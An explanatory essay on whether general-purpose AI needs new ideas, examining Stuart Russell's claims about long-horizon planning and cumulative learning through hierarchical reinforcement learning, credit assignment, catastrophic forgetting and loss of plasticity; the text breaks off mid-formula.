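# Does general-purpose AI need new ideas? Long-horizon decisions and the cumulative use of knowledge

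## The claim and what would make it true

General-purpose AI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that could quickly learn to do well at any task people do well. For most of the field's history, each AI system did one thing, such as playing chess or finding routes, but researchers wanted the general kind from the start. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of the field, predicted that within a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Researchers still disagree about what stands in the way. Some think present methods need only more data and computing power, while others think the field needs new ideas.

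Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, belongs to the second camp. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell (2022) defined general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to reach a high standard in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, do well. The test is how quickly a system learns something new, so a long list of existing abilities does not satisfy it. Because groups count, the definition also covers the work of whole organisations, such as designing a bridge or running an election, and therefore includes long projects and accumulated expertise.

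Russell did not think such systems were close. He considered it overly optimistic to rely on more data or computing power, and wrote that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs in several areas. These included language understanding as well as "decision-making over long timescales and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning". He argued briefly that language systems of the time processed, in a few days, thousands of times more text than any person has ever read, yet their grasp of language was brittle and often parrot-like. This argument concerns only language, and it dates from when GPT-3 was the standard example. The essay has little direct argument about the other two abilities, so most of the reasoning about them has to come from his earlier work.

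Russell added that breakthroughs of this kind are inherently unpredictable. He quoted John McCarthy, an early pioneer of the field, who told a newspaper interviewer in 1977, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first, and estimated the wait at anything from five to 500 years. Russell thought this still held in 2022. He saw no fundamental obstacle to general-purpose AI and expected heavy investment to keep producing advances, but he would not predict when they would come.

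### Where the two abilities come from

They come from a list of four missing breakthroughs that Russell (2019) described in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers: language with common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering high-level actions, and managing a machine's own thinking by choosing which computations are worth doing. He wrote that there might be more after those, but not very many.

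His example of cumulative learning is the detection of gravitational waves in September 2015. Physicists at the LIGO observatory recognised the merger of two distant black holes because they had worked out from Einstein's theory what shape the signal should have. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from raw sensory data without the many concepts, such as mass, force and field, that earlier people had formed and written down.

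Russell drew two requirements from the case. A learner has to use what it knows to decide which data bear on a new question. Baseball fixtures, for example, help to predict traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge but not gravitational waves. The learner also has to form new concepts and reason with them. A robot watching backgammon might notice that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two. It could memorise the six rolls after which this happens (1-1, 2-2 and so on), or it could form the concept of doubles and state the rule in one line. Russell wrote that programs could already do this in simple cases, but that the number of possible new concepts becomes enormous for complex theories.

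Russell argued that nobody can plan a year in muscle movements. He estimated that a PhD takes a trillion elementary actions. People cope by planning in large units, such as buying a plane ticket, and filling in the details as the moment approaches. The algorithms of 2019 could already build complex plans if someone supplied a hierarchy of such units, but they couldn't construct the hierarchy themselves. Engineers can train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for getting its head away from the ground, but then the engineers have supplied the idea of standing. Russell wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful. He called the ability to discover such high-level actions the most important step still needed for human-level AI.

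He wrote that people inherit their stock of large actions through language and culture. This now weakens his argument a little, because language models learn from a written record of that same culture and may get a good part of the stock without discovering any of it.

Russell gave much the same list in interviews. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about the book, he again ranked planning over long timescales first. He said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could look 60 or more moves ahead, while driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions. In 2020 he told a Carnegie Council podcast that he had "no doubt" that current technology would not improve past human intelligence unless researchers solved several open problems, including how to decide over long timescales and how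 to build concepts on top of concepts. The 2022 wording is milder, since the scaling route there only "seems" overly optimistic. The list is also looser and no longer includes the management of thinking by name.

### How a current language model is made and run

People now test Russell's claim mostly on large language models and the software around them. A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, according to the 2026 Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

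In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, including facts and grammar that nobody entered by hand.

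In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or whole sequences of actions, and each attempt receives a score. With verifiable rewards, a program scores each attempt, for example by checking the answer to a mathematical problem or running tests on code. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Scaling means using more data, parameters or computation in these stages while keeping the method largely the same.

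After training, the developer normally freezes the weights and releases the model, so nothing a user types changes the weights. Within a session, the model also has its context window, the text and other data it can attend to at one time. If a user pastes in the manual of an unfamiliar machine, the model can answer questions about that machine. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved the material. The developer can train the model again and issue a new version, but that is a separate and much slower process.

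In Russell's textbook sense, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat. People who build on language models use the word more narrowly, for a model that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. The model only outputs text. A surrounding program, the harness, reads that text, runs any command or web search it contains, and adds the result to the context window for the next step. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. When the window fills, the harness may have the model write a summary, discard older material, and keep notes in files that the model can open later.

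An agent can retain information for days while its weights stay fixed. It is an open question whether this is the cumulative use of knowledge Russell had in mind or only effective storage and retrieval.

### Finishing long tasks and building on earlier learning

The two abilities Russell named are easy to confuse. Someone renovating her kitchen over three months has to order the cabinets before the old ones come out, book the plumber ahead of the tiler, keep to a budget, and notice in week five that a late delivery disrupts the plan for week eight. She can do all of this with skills she already had and a well-kept binder. If she renovates another kitchen next year and does no better, she will still have completed two long tasks, even though her experience with the first didn't improve her work on the second.

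A child learning arithmetic shows the other ability, the cumulative use of knowledge. No lesson lasts longer than an hour, so she never has to finish a long task. But multiplication builds on addition, and fractions build on multiplication. If she came to every lesson with only the first week's knowledge, she would never learn fractions, however well she did during the hour.

A machine could complete long tasks without learning from one task to the next, or the reverse. An agent with careful notes might finish a month-long software project and start the next one having learned nothing from the first. Another system might improve with every five-minute puzzle and still lose track of a job that lasts a day. Russell made a similar point about older programs in the 2022 essay, observing that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but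 cannot remember. An experiment on the length of tasks is therefore weak evidence about learning across tasks, and vice versa.

The separation weakens as projects get longer. The third year of a PhD depends on what the student learned in the first two, and notes can't fully replace that learning. Russell's own account of planning also suggests this, because a stock of high-level actions, each built from smaller ones, is itself accumulated knowledge. A system that is weak at learning should therefore fail to finish very long tasks.

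### Three claims in one, and two ways to read them

Russell's position contains three claims, and a result can count against one of them while it leaves the others standing:

- Present systems lack the two abilities.
- Scaling will not supply them.
- Nobody can schedule the ideas that would supply them.

The claim that the abilities are missing is about systems at a particular date, so it could have been true in 2022 and be false now. Researchers can check it by giving a system long tasks, or a series of related tasks, and comparing its results with people's.

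The claim about scaling is a prediction about a method. A gap in today's systems does not establish it, because the gap may be closing. The best test is to make models larger without changing the method. A plateau would support Russell, and steady improvement up to human level would refute him. Clean evidence is scarce because, in practice, developers change size and method together. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the 2019 book for his newsletter, disagreed with Russell on this point. He could imagine learning alone producing powerful AI without the breakthroughs on the list. On that view, machines would still need the abilities, but they would acquire them through training, without researchers having to invent them.

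Russell's favourite example in the book of why breakthroughs can't be scheduled is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction, and anyone who cites Russell for the view that general-purpose AI must be far off has misread him. It is also a single, famous case, picked because the timing was so striking. A run of successful dated forecasts about these abilities would count against Russell's claim. The claim would also lose most of its force if scaling is enough, because companies can plan computer purchases in a way they can't plan discoveries.

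How much Russell is claiming depends on what counts as a conceptual breakthrough, and his writing supports two answers. In *Human Compatible* he imagined the leading experts working as one team, with unlimited resources, to combine all the field's best ideas into a single system. He wrote that the result "would be failure". This suggests a strong reading, in which the field needs a new kind of algorithm. His later remarks fit that reading. In the 2022 essay he forecast that AI would swing back towards modular systems built on logic and probability. In *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, which Hindustan Times published ahead of an AI summit in India in 2026, he described the field as "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits when it should be developing more expressive methods that resemble computer programs.

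Twelve pages after describing the imaginary team, however, Russell wrote that the discovery of high-level actions, the step he ranked as most important, could come at any moment, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". This is the weak reading, in which the parts exist and someone has to find the combination. The two passages don't quite contradict each other, because one concerns the whole of human-level AI and the other a single ingredient. But they suggest very different amounts of remaining work.

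A single system built by known methods (a neural network, next-token prediction, reinforcement learning, a harness with notes) could refute the strong reading if it finished long, unfamiliar projects as reliably as skilled people do and improved from one project to the next at about the same rate as they do. Failure by today's systems would not prove the strong reading, since they may just have had too little of the right kind of training.

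Two results would count against the weak reading. If the existing recipe reaches that standard through size alone, no new combination was necessary. If well-funded teams try the obvious combinations of memory, planning and continued learning, and all of them stall at about the same level, the existing methods are probably insufficient and the strong reading becomes more likely.

The line between a new combination of existing methods and ordinary engineering is unclear, so either side can classify an advance to suit its case after the fact. For example, reinforcement learning and language models both existed before anyone used the one to train the other on long chains of reasoning. That step could be called a breakthrough on the weak reading, or more of the same training. A workable rule is to count a new way of representing, learning or deciding as an idea, even if every component is old,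 and to count longer runs, more practice tasks and a bigger context window as scaling. By that rule, the first use of reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason was a modest new idea, and most of the enlargement that followed was scaling.

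## Why decisions over long timescales are hard for machines

A machine that plans by looking ahead has to choose among sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If b actions are available at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. With two choices per step, ten steps allow 1,024 sequences, and sixty steps allow about 10^18. Checking every sequence becomes impractical after a few dozen steps.

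Ordinary life takes far more steps than the 60 moves AlphaGo looks ahead. Russell estimated in an interview at a physics conference (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Quanta Magazine, 2015) that a person performs about 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that coming to the conference to give his talk took about 1.3 billion. Even with two choices per action, the number of possible sequences for that trip has about 390 million digits.

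Programs that play board games don't check every sequence either. A chess program looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and picks the move that leads to the best estimate. AlphaGo also estimated positions, and it focused its computation on the branches most likely to improve its decision. Go has about 10^170 positions, as Russell noted in the 2022 essay, whereas the older methods of economics and operations research typically handle a million at most. The crudest kind of planning examines all b^d sequences, and a good estimate of a situation's value removes most of that computation. But the planner then has to estimate how promising a half-finished bridge or a second-year PhD is, and the evidence for that may arrive years later.

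### Planning in larger steps

The saving from planning in large units, as people do, is easy to calculate.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, with 10 choices at each. There are 10^1000 possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If the planner instead chooses among 10 larger actions that each last 100 steps, it makes only 10 decisions, and there are 10^10 possible plans, few enough for a computer to check.

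But somebody must already have worked out how to carry out each larger action, and 100 steps with 10 choices each still allow 10^100 sequences. With more levels, a planner could divide the task into 10 large actions, each of those into 10 medium ones, and each medium one into 10 single steps. That makes 111 small planning problems (1 + 10 + 100) with 10^10 sequences each, or about 10^12 sequences in total. This works only if the planner can decide each part mostly independently of the others, but in a kitchen, for example, the position of the sink affects the plumbing, the cabinets and the tiles. The larger actions may also be unable to produce the best of the 10^1000 sequences.

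Human Go players seem to gain a lot from thinking this way. Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that AlphaGo did millions or billions of units of computation per move, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, probably did no more than a few thousand. Lee's thinking was more varied, and could include goals such as keeping a group of stones alive.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a precise definition of a larger action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called it an option and gave it three parts:

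- an initiation set, which lists the situations where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which picks the next small action in each situation while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The agent can start it when a door is present, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the agent recognises that the door is open. Because the policy responds to what happens, an option is more flexible than a recorded series of movements. A single small action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can mix large and small actions.

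To choose among options, the planner needs a prediction of what each one would lead to. The value V of a situation s is then:

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ P(s, o, s′) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the reward the agent can expect to collect while option o runs. The sum covers every situation s′ in which the option might end, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. P(s, o, s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step the option takes. The rewards in r(s, o) are discounted in the same way.

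For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose a planner is comparing two options that earn nothing along the way. One takes ten steps to reach a place worth 1, and the other takes five steps to reach a place worth 0.5. Their discounted values are 0.9^10 × 1, or about 0.35, and 0.9^5 × 0.5, or about 0.30. The planner picks the longer option without considering any individual step.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the planner starts with rough guesses and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Sutton and colleagues showed how much options can speed this up in a small grid world of four rooms joined by hallways. When the planner used only single moves up, down, left or right, each round of calculation spread accurate values one cell further from the goal. With ready-made options for walking to each room's two hallways, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

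That was a favourable case because the goal was itself a hallway. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone couldn't solve the task, but together with single moves they gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round. The researchers also warned that adding larger actions indiscriminately can slow planning, since there are more options to consider.

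### Finding good options is harder than using them

In the four-room experiment, the researchers supplied the hallway options. Later in the same paper, an agent learned from its own random movements how to walk to each hallway, but only after the researchers had specified which cells were worth reaching. They left open where such subgoals come from.

The question was still open sixteen years later, when Russell gave Quanta Magazine the example of DQN, a Google DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. DQN failed at games where a person would think of unlocking a door and so would know to fetch the key. Russell said a machine could never really make progress on such a task without some representation of "unlock the door".

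A planner that already has a dozen options can compare a dozen predictions, but a program that has to discover its options must choose the starting conditions, policy and stopping rule for each one, and how useful each option is depends on the others in the set. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes this as a combinatorial problem.

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai et al., 2018) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning method finish within a given number of rounds, even when the result of every action is certain. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time as the cases grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a set whose size is within a fixed multiple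 of the smallest, however large that multiple is.

These proofs are about finding the best possible set of larger actions in the worst case. People can't solve NP-hard problems in general either, but they still come up with useful larger actions, so the proofs don't show that machines can't. They do make it unlikely that one efficient method will work for every problem.

Researchers therefore rely on rules of thumb. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation, describes a popular one, which is to choose subgoals first and then build options that reach them as quickly as possible. The subgoals might be bottlenecks such as doorways, or places that lead to much more novel experience than the agent had just before. Both rules find the doorways in a building. But Klissarov and colleagues point out that it is unclear how such rules relate to the agent's overall performance,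 and that options perfectly suited to one task can do severe harm in another. An agent that seeks novelty can also mistake noise for it, and may learn to stay in front of a television showing static because the picture is always new.

Finding a task's structure can also take more experience and computation than solving the task directly with small actions, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. The extra work is worthwhile when the agent can reuse its options on many later tasks, but an agent that starts every task afresh has to repeat it each time.

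Some programs have discovered good options by themselves. In *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, Wan and Sutton (2022) tested an algorithm in a variant of the four-room world. It favoured sets that let an agent earn a high reward using few options in a row, with few to choose from at each point. The discovered options matched two human-designed ones on this measure and in how much computation planning took. They also made sense to a human observer, as they seemed to lead to the entrances of the rooms. Machines can therefore discover good options in principle, but the four-room world is simple enough that a person can find them by looking at a map.

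In his 2019 book, Russell mentioned a more ambitious attempt, a DeepMind system that played a capture-the-flag video game at human level. Its developers claimed that it built up a hierarchy over time. Russell wasn't completely sure what the claim meant, but it sounded to him like progress.

### One reward after thousands of decisions

Credit assignment, working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure, gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and receives one score at the end. The simplest kind of training makes all of those decisions more likely if the score is high and less likely if it is low, regardless of whether each one was good. Training needs many attempts to distinguish the good decisions, which appear more often in the successful attempts.

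As a rough calculation, suppose n decisions contribute equally and independently to the score. Each then accounts for 1/n of the variation in the score, so the number of attempts needed to detect the effect of any one decision grows about in proportion to n. Each attempt is also n steps long, so the total experience needed grows roughly as n². Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 multiplies it by 10,000. In real tasks, a few decisions often matter much more than the others, which makes those few easier to find. Even then, nobody can let an agent carry out a million building projects that each take a year, although it can play millions of short games.

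Discounting also causes trouble. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.00003, so an early decision that led to it gets almost no credit. Moving γ closer to 1 gives the distant reward more weight, but then chance events in the steps in between also affect the result.

Grouping steps into larger actions makes the problem easier. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose experiment consists of a few important choices, such as how to prepare the data and how to measure success, each carried out through many keystrokes. She can find out which choices mattered by reviewing them, whereas reviewing every keystroke would be impractical. Once she knows which part went wrong, she can search it for the typo. In the calculation above, grouping 10,000 steps into 100 larger actions reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of about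 100.

Engineers can also add rewards along the way, for example by scoring each component before the whole program runs. This works well when the parts are obvious. In an open-ended project, choosing which milestones to reward is much the same problem as choosing subgoals, and an agent may learn to reach a badly chosen milestone without getting closer to the real goal.

People often need only one failure to learn the lesson, because they reason about causes. A cook who oversalts the soup doesn't have to make it a thousand times to find out which decision was responsible. A language model can attempt something similar by reading the record of a failed run and using general knowledge to diagnose it. A correct diagnosis replaces many attempts, and the n² estimate no longer applies. The estimate is therefore about learning from scores alone, and is a much weaker argument against a system that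 can explain its failures. Such a system must still store the explanation to do better next time.

### Errors that accumulate

An agent may have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. If each step succeeds with probability p, and all n steps have to succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time.

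The same formula gives a reason for optimism. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. Reducing the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer. By this argument, steady improvements in accuracy could greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish, which researchers now call its time horizon, without any new idea.

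The formula p^n holds only if every step is necessary, errors are independent of one another, and no error is corrected. It can be badly wrong otherwise, as the four-room world shows. Each move there went in the intended direction only two times out of three, so a ten-move walk would have less than a 2% chance of going exactly to plan. The hallway options still worked because, after a slip, the policy picked the best move from the agent's new cell.

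Over a long task, noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes, its rate of lasting errors per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c). At 99% accuracy per step, repairing nine errors out of ten raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%, and of finishing 1,000 steps from almost nothing to about 37%.

Sutton and colleagues worked out a version of this for options. While an option is running, the agent can compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping and choosing again, and switch if choosing again is worth more. They proved that this does at least as well as following every option to its end, provided the agent's value estimates are correct. If they are wrong, the agent can abandon a good plan or persist with a bad one.

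Errors are also easy to correct in the four-room world, because the agent always knows where it is and can undo any wrong move by walking back. In a kitchen renovation, somebody may order cabinets in the wrong size in week two and discover it in week six, after the plumber has placed the pipes to fit them. An unnoticed error makes later steps more likely to fail, so the true chance of success can be lower than p^n. A model that misunderstood the task may also repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its own work. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on noticing errors early and being able to reverse them. Both are much easier when writing software with good automatic tests than when deciding which product to develop.

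Long timescales also make planning inside a learned world model harder, because each predicted step starts from the previous prediction and small inaccuracies build up. A planner that predicts the result of a whole option covers the same period with fewer predictions and, as Klissarov and colleagues note, accumulates less error.

### Does language already supply the larger actions?

When Russell made his argument, the natural examples were robots and game programs, which started with almost no knowledge. Language models learn from text that contains names, and often instructions, for an enormous number of high-level actions, such as applying for a visa, auditing accounts or replanting a field. Someone could therefore reply to Russell that machines don't have to discover high-level actions because people have already done it for them. Klissarov and colleagues expect existing knowledge, including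 language models, to make discovery easier, and they describe a robot that plans over skills with ordinary meanings instead of searching through motor commands.

The definition of an option lets us check how much of what an agent needs can come from language. To turn a name such as "replant the flooded field" into an option, the agent must know when it may start, how to proceed and when it has finished. Farming manuals cover a good deal of this. To use the value equation, the agent must also predict how long replanting this particular field will take, what it will cost and how likely it is to fail. General texts give at best an average, so the agent has to learn the details of this field from experience or by asking.

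The reply from language is much stronger for software and office work than for physical work. On a computer, the small actions are mostly text, so a model that can describe how to set up a database can usually also type the commands. Handling seedlings in a field requires muscle movements that no manual contains.

In those cases the reply is a good one. Most long projects consist of familiar activities in a new arrangement. An accountant closing the books at year-end rarely needs an action that nobody has named. If a model can plan with actions people have already named, and carry out its plans reliably, it can do a large share of the long tasks people do without discovering new ones.

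Russell first notes that people had to develop the existing stock of actions. He pointed out in the book that getting a seat on an aeroplane in 1910 took research, letters and negotiation with aviation pioneers. "Buying a plane ticket" became a single action only after people had built the institutions behind it. He also wanted machines to find useful actions that people haven't yet discovered or named. His definition of general-purpose AI includes whatever groups of people can do, and that includes inventing new ways of working, especially in science. A system confined to the existing stock would fall short of that definition, even if it did most office work well.

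Some larger actions are easier to invent than others, though. Programmers often create new ones by writing functions, and Klissarov and colleagues compare options to functions for this reason. A function has conditions under which it works, a series of instructions and a point at which it returns. When a language model writes a function for a recurring chore in a project, it combines known actions into a new one and names it. So language models don't lack the ability to combine actions into new ones.

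It is harder to recognise which of countless possible combinations of actions is worth having in an unfamiliar setting, where no existing word or custom suggests it. Researchers have no general method for this, and Klissarov and colleagues say in the opening of their survey that it is still unclear what counts as good structure. Trained models might still be able to do it. People invent useful actions without knowing an algorithm for doing so, and a network might learn to do the same from their examples. But a model that writes a sensible plan for a conference trip provides no evidence either way, because people had already invented every action in the plan.

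A fair test would need an environment in which the useful larger actions have no names. Researchers could generate artificial worlds with unfamiliar rules, where a solution takes thousands of small steps and depends on a few intermediate actions unlike any human activity. They would give the agent the small actions and the goal, but no hints about how to divide the task. They would then check whether it settles on new larger actions with clear conditions for starting and stopping, and whether it reuses them in later problems from the same world. Removing the new actions from the agent's notes or program should make it noticeably worse. If it doesn't, they may be labels the agent attached after solving the problem in some other way. Researchers could judge the results against Wan and Sutton's comparison with human-designed options and against the results of people who get the same amount of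 practice.

If an agent built by present methods did about as well as people on such a test, the main part of Russell's case on long timescales would no longer hold. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have lost track of its work or made too many small mistakes to reach the point where it needed a larger action. The researchers would therefore also have to run the agent with the right larger actions supplied. If it succeeded with them and failed without them, it would lack the ability to discover those actions itself.

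## Why building on earlier learning is hard for neural networks

An agent that discovers a useful larger action gains little unless it can reuse it on later tasks, and the same is true of facts, concepts and skills. To build on earlier learning, a system has to remember what it learned and use it to learn new things faster. It could do the first without the second, like a student who remembers every lesson but takes as long to learn the tenth subject as the first.

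### How new training overwrites old

A neural network spreads what it has learned across one shared set of weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce the error on that task, and nothing in the standard procedure preserves the values that earlier tasks depend on. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

Training a neural network on a new task can undo what it learned from an earlier one, even if the network has only a single weight w. Suppose the error on task A is (w − 1)² and the error on task B is (w − 3)², so the best value of w is 1 for A and 3 for B. Training on A moves w to 1. Training on B then moves it to 3, because training now reduces only B's error. The error on B falls to zero, but the error on A rises from zero to 4.

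Training on the old and new tasks together avoids the sudden loss of earlier learning, because each training step accounts for errors on both. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a version of this, blending old data with new, as one of the workarounds AI companies rely on. But this requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, objected that the amount of data to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

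Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, keeps only a record of where the weights ended up after task A and how much each one mattered. While the network learns task B, the program minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (w_i − a_i)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, and a_i is the value of weight i after training on task A. F_i measures how sharply A's error rises when weight i moves away from that value, and near a minimum it equals the second derivative of A's error. λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for A.

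In the one-weight network, the second derivative of (w − 1)² is 2, so F is 2. With λ = 1, which weights the tasks equally, the program minimises (w − 3)² + (w − 1)². The minimum is at w = 2, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. Raising λ to 9 moves w to 1.2, which cuts the error on A to 0.04 but raises the error on B to 3.24. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old abilities (stability) and being able to learn new ones (plasticity) the stability-plasticity trade-off.

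No training method can avoid the trade-off in this network, because no value of w suits both tasks. Adding a second weight can make a shared solution possible. Suppose A's error is (w₁ − 1)², B's error is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², and training on A has left the weights at 1 and 0. Ordinary training on B moves both weights by the same amount, to 2 and 1, and A's error rises to 1. The penalty pulls w₁ back toward 1 but leaves w₂ free to change, so the weights settle at 1 and 2 and both errors are zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues relied on such solutions existing, since a network with many more weights than it needs probably has a good solution for B close to its old solution for A.

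They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network got worse at the first task once it began learning the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

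The researchers also trained networks on sets of ten Atari games. Each game was worth at most 1 point, awarded for playing at human level or above. With plain training, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10, while the network with the penalty learned several games. That network also had a few weights reserved for each game and a module for recognising which game it was playing.

The method did not solve the problem of forgetting. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, a 2021 review, noted that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that a later researcher had questioned its use for more. Transformer's article describes forgetting as being as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks of 35 years earlier. It also mentions, without giving figures, some evidence that larger models may forget more, which would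 count against the argument from spare capacity.

Forgetting is one reason developers freeze weights, and misuse is another. Transformer points out that if a public model updated itself on every user's feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can have all its old data available and still become worse at learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, is the best-known demonstration of this. The researchers paired the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create as many as half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. One network learned the tasks in sequence. For each task, it made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones.

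The tasks stayed equally difficult over time, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks meant that the network was losing its ability to learn. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they typically performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is much simpler and has no hidden layers.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to distinguish five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. It continued to train on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a decline in accuracy. At first its earlier training helped it beat networks trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds its accuracy began to fall relative to theirs, and at 100 kinds it was 5% lower.

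The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

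In the declining networks, many units (the small calculations that make up each layer) had become dormant or similar to one another. Dormant units are hard to revive by ordinary training. One common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and training does not correct it while it is stuck at zero.

Dohare and colleagues proposed a repair called continual backpropagation, which restarts a few of the least useful units during training. The program keeps a running score of each unit's influence on the next layer. At every step, it multiplies the old score by 0.99, then adds 0.01 times the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights.

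Occasionally, the program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the restarted unit does not disturb what the network already does. The unit's score starts at zero, so the program does not replace it again for a fixed number of updates. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, the program replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

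This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. With a small additional penalty on large weights, it also kept the simulated robot walking. Dohare and colleagues concluded that sustained deep learning needs a random component on top of ordinary training, but their own results were more mixed. L2 regularisation, an old technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero and adds nothing random, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. This evidence suggested that modest changes to known methods could treat loss of plasticity.

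In later work, both the problem and the repair look more dependent on the setting. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, pointed out that most experiments switch tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, for example by mixing growing amounts of new data with the old, plasticity loss fell substantially. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, whereas an abrupt change can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution.

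*Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using images, and found only marginal improvements. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that on a set of simulated movement tasks, continual backpropagation generally did no better than the algorithm it was supposed to improve. The paper suggests that the bottleneck there was keeping old learning. A newer fix showed promise in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), but the transformer used to test it had only four blocks of layers, and the paper describes that test as an initial diagnostic.

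*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on language models. Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the *Nature* paper. The researchers used eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the embedding table (the part that turns tokens into numbers). They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, and then started again with fresh text. After each round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it.

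Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, and the larger ones generally held out longer. The researchers fitted this formula for when the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

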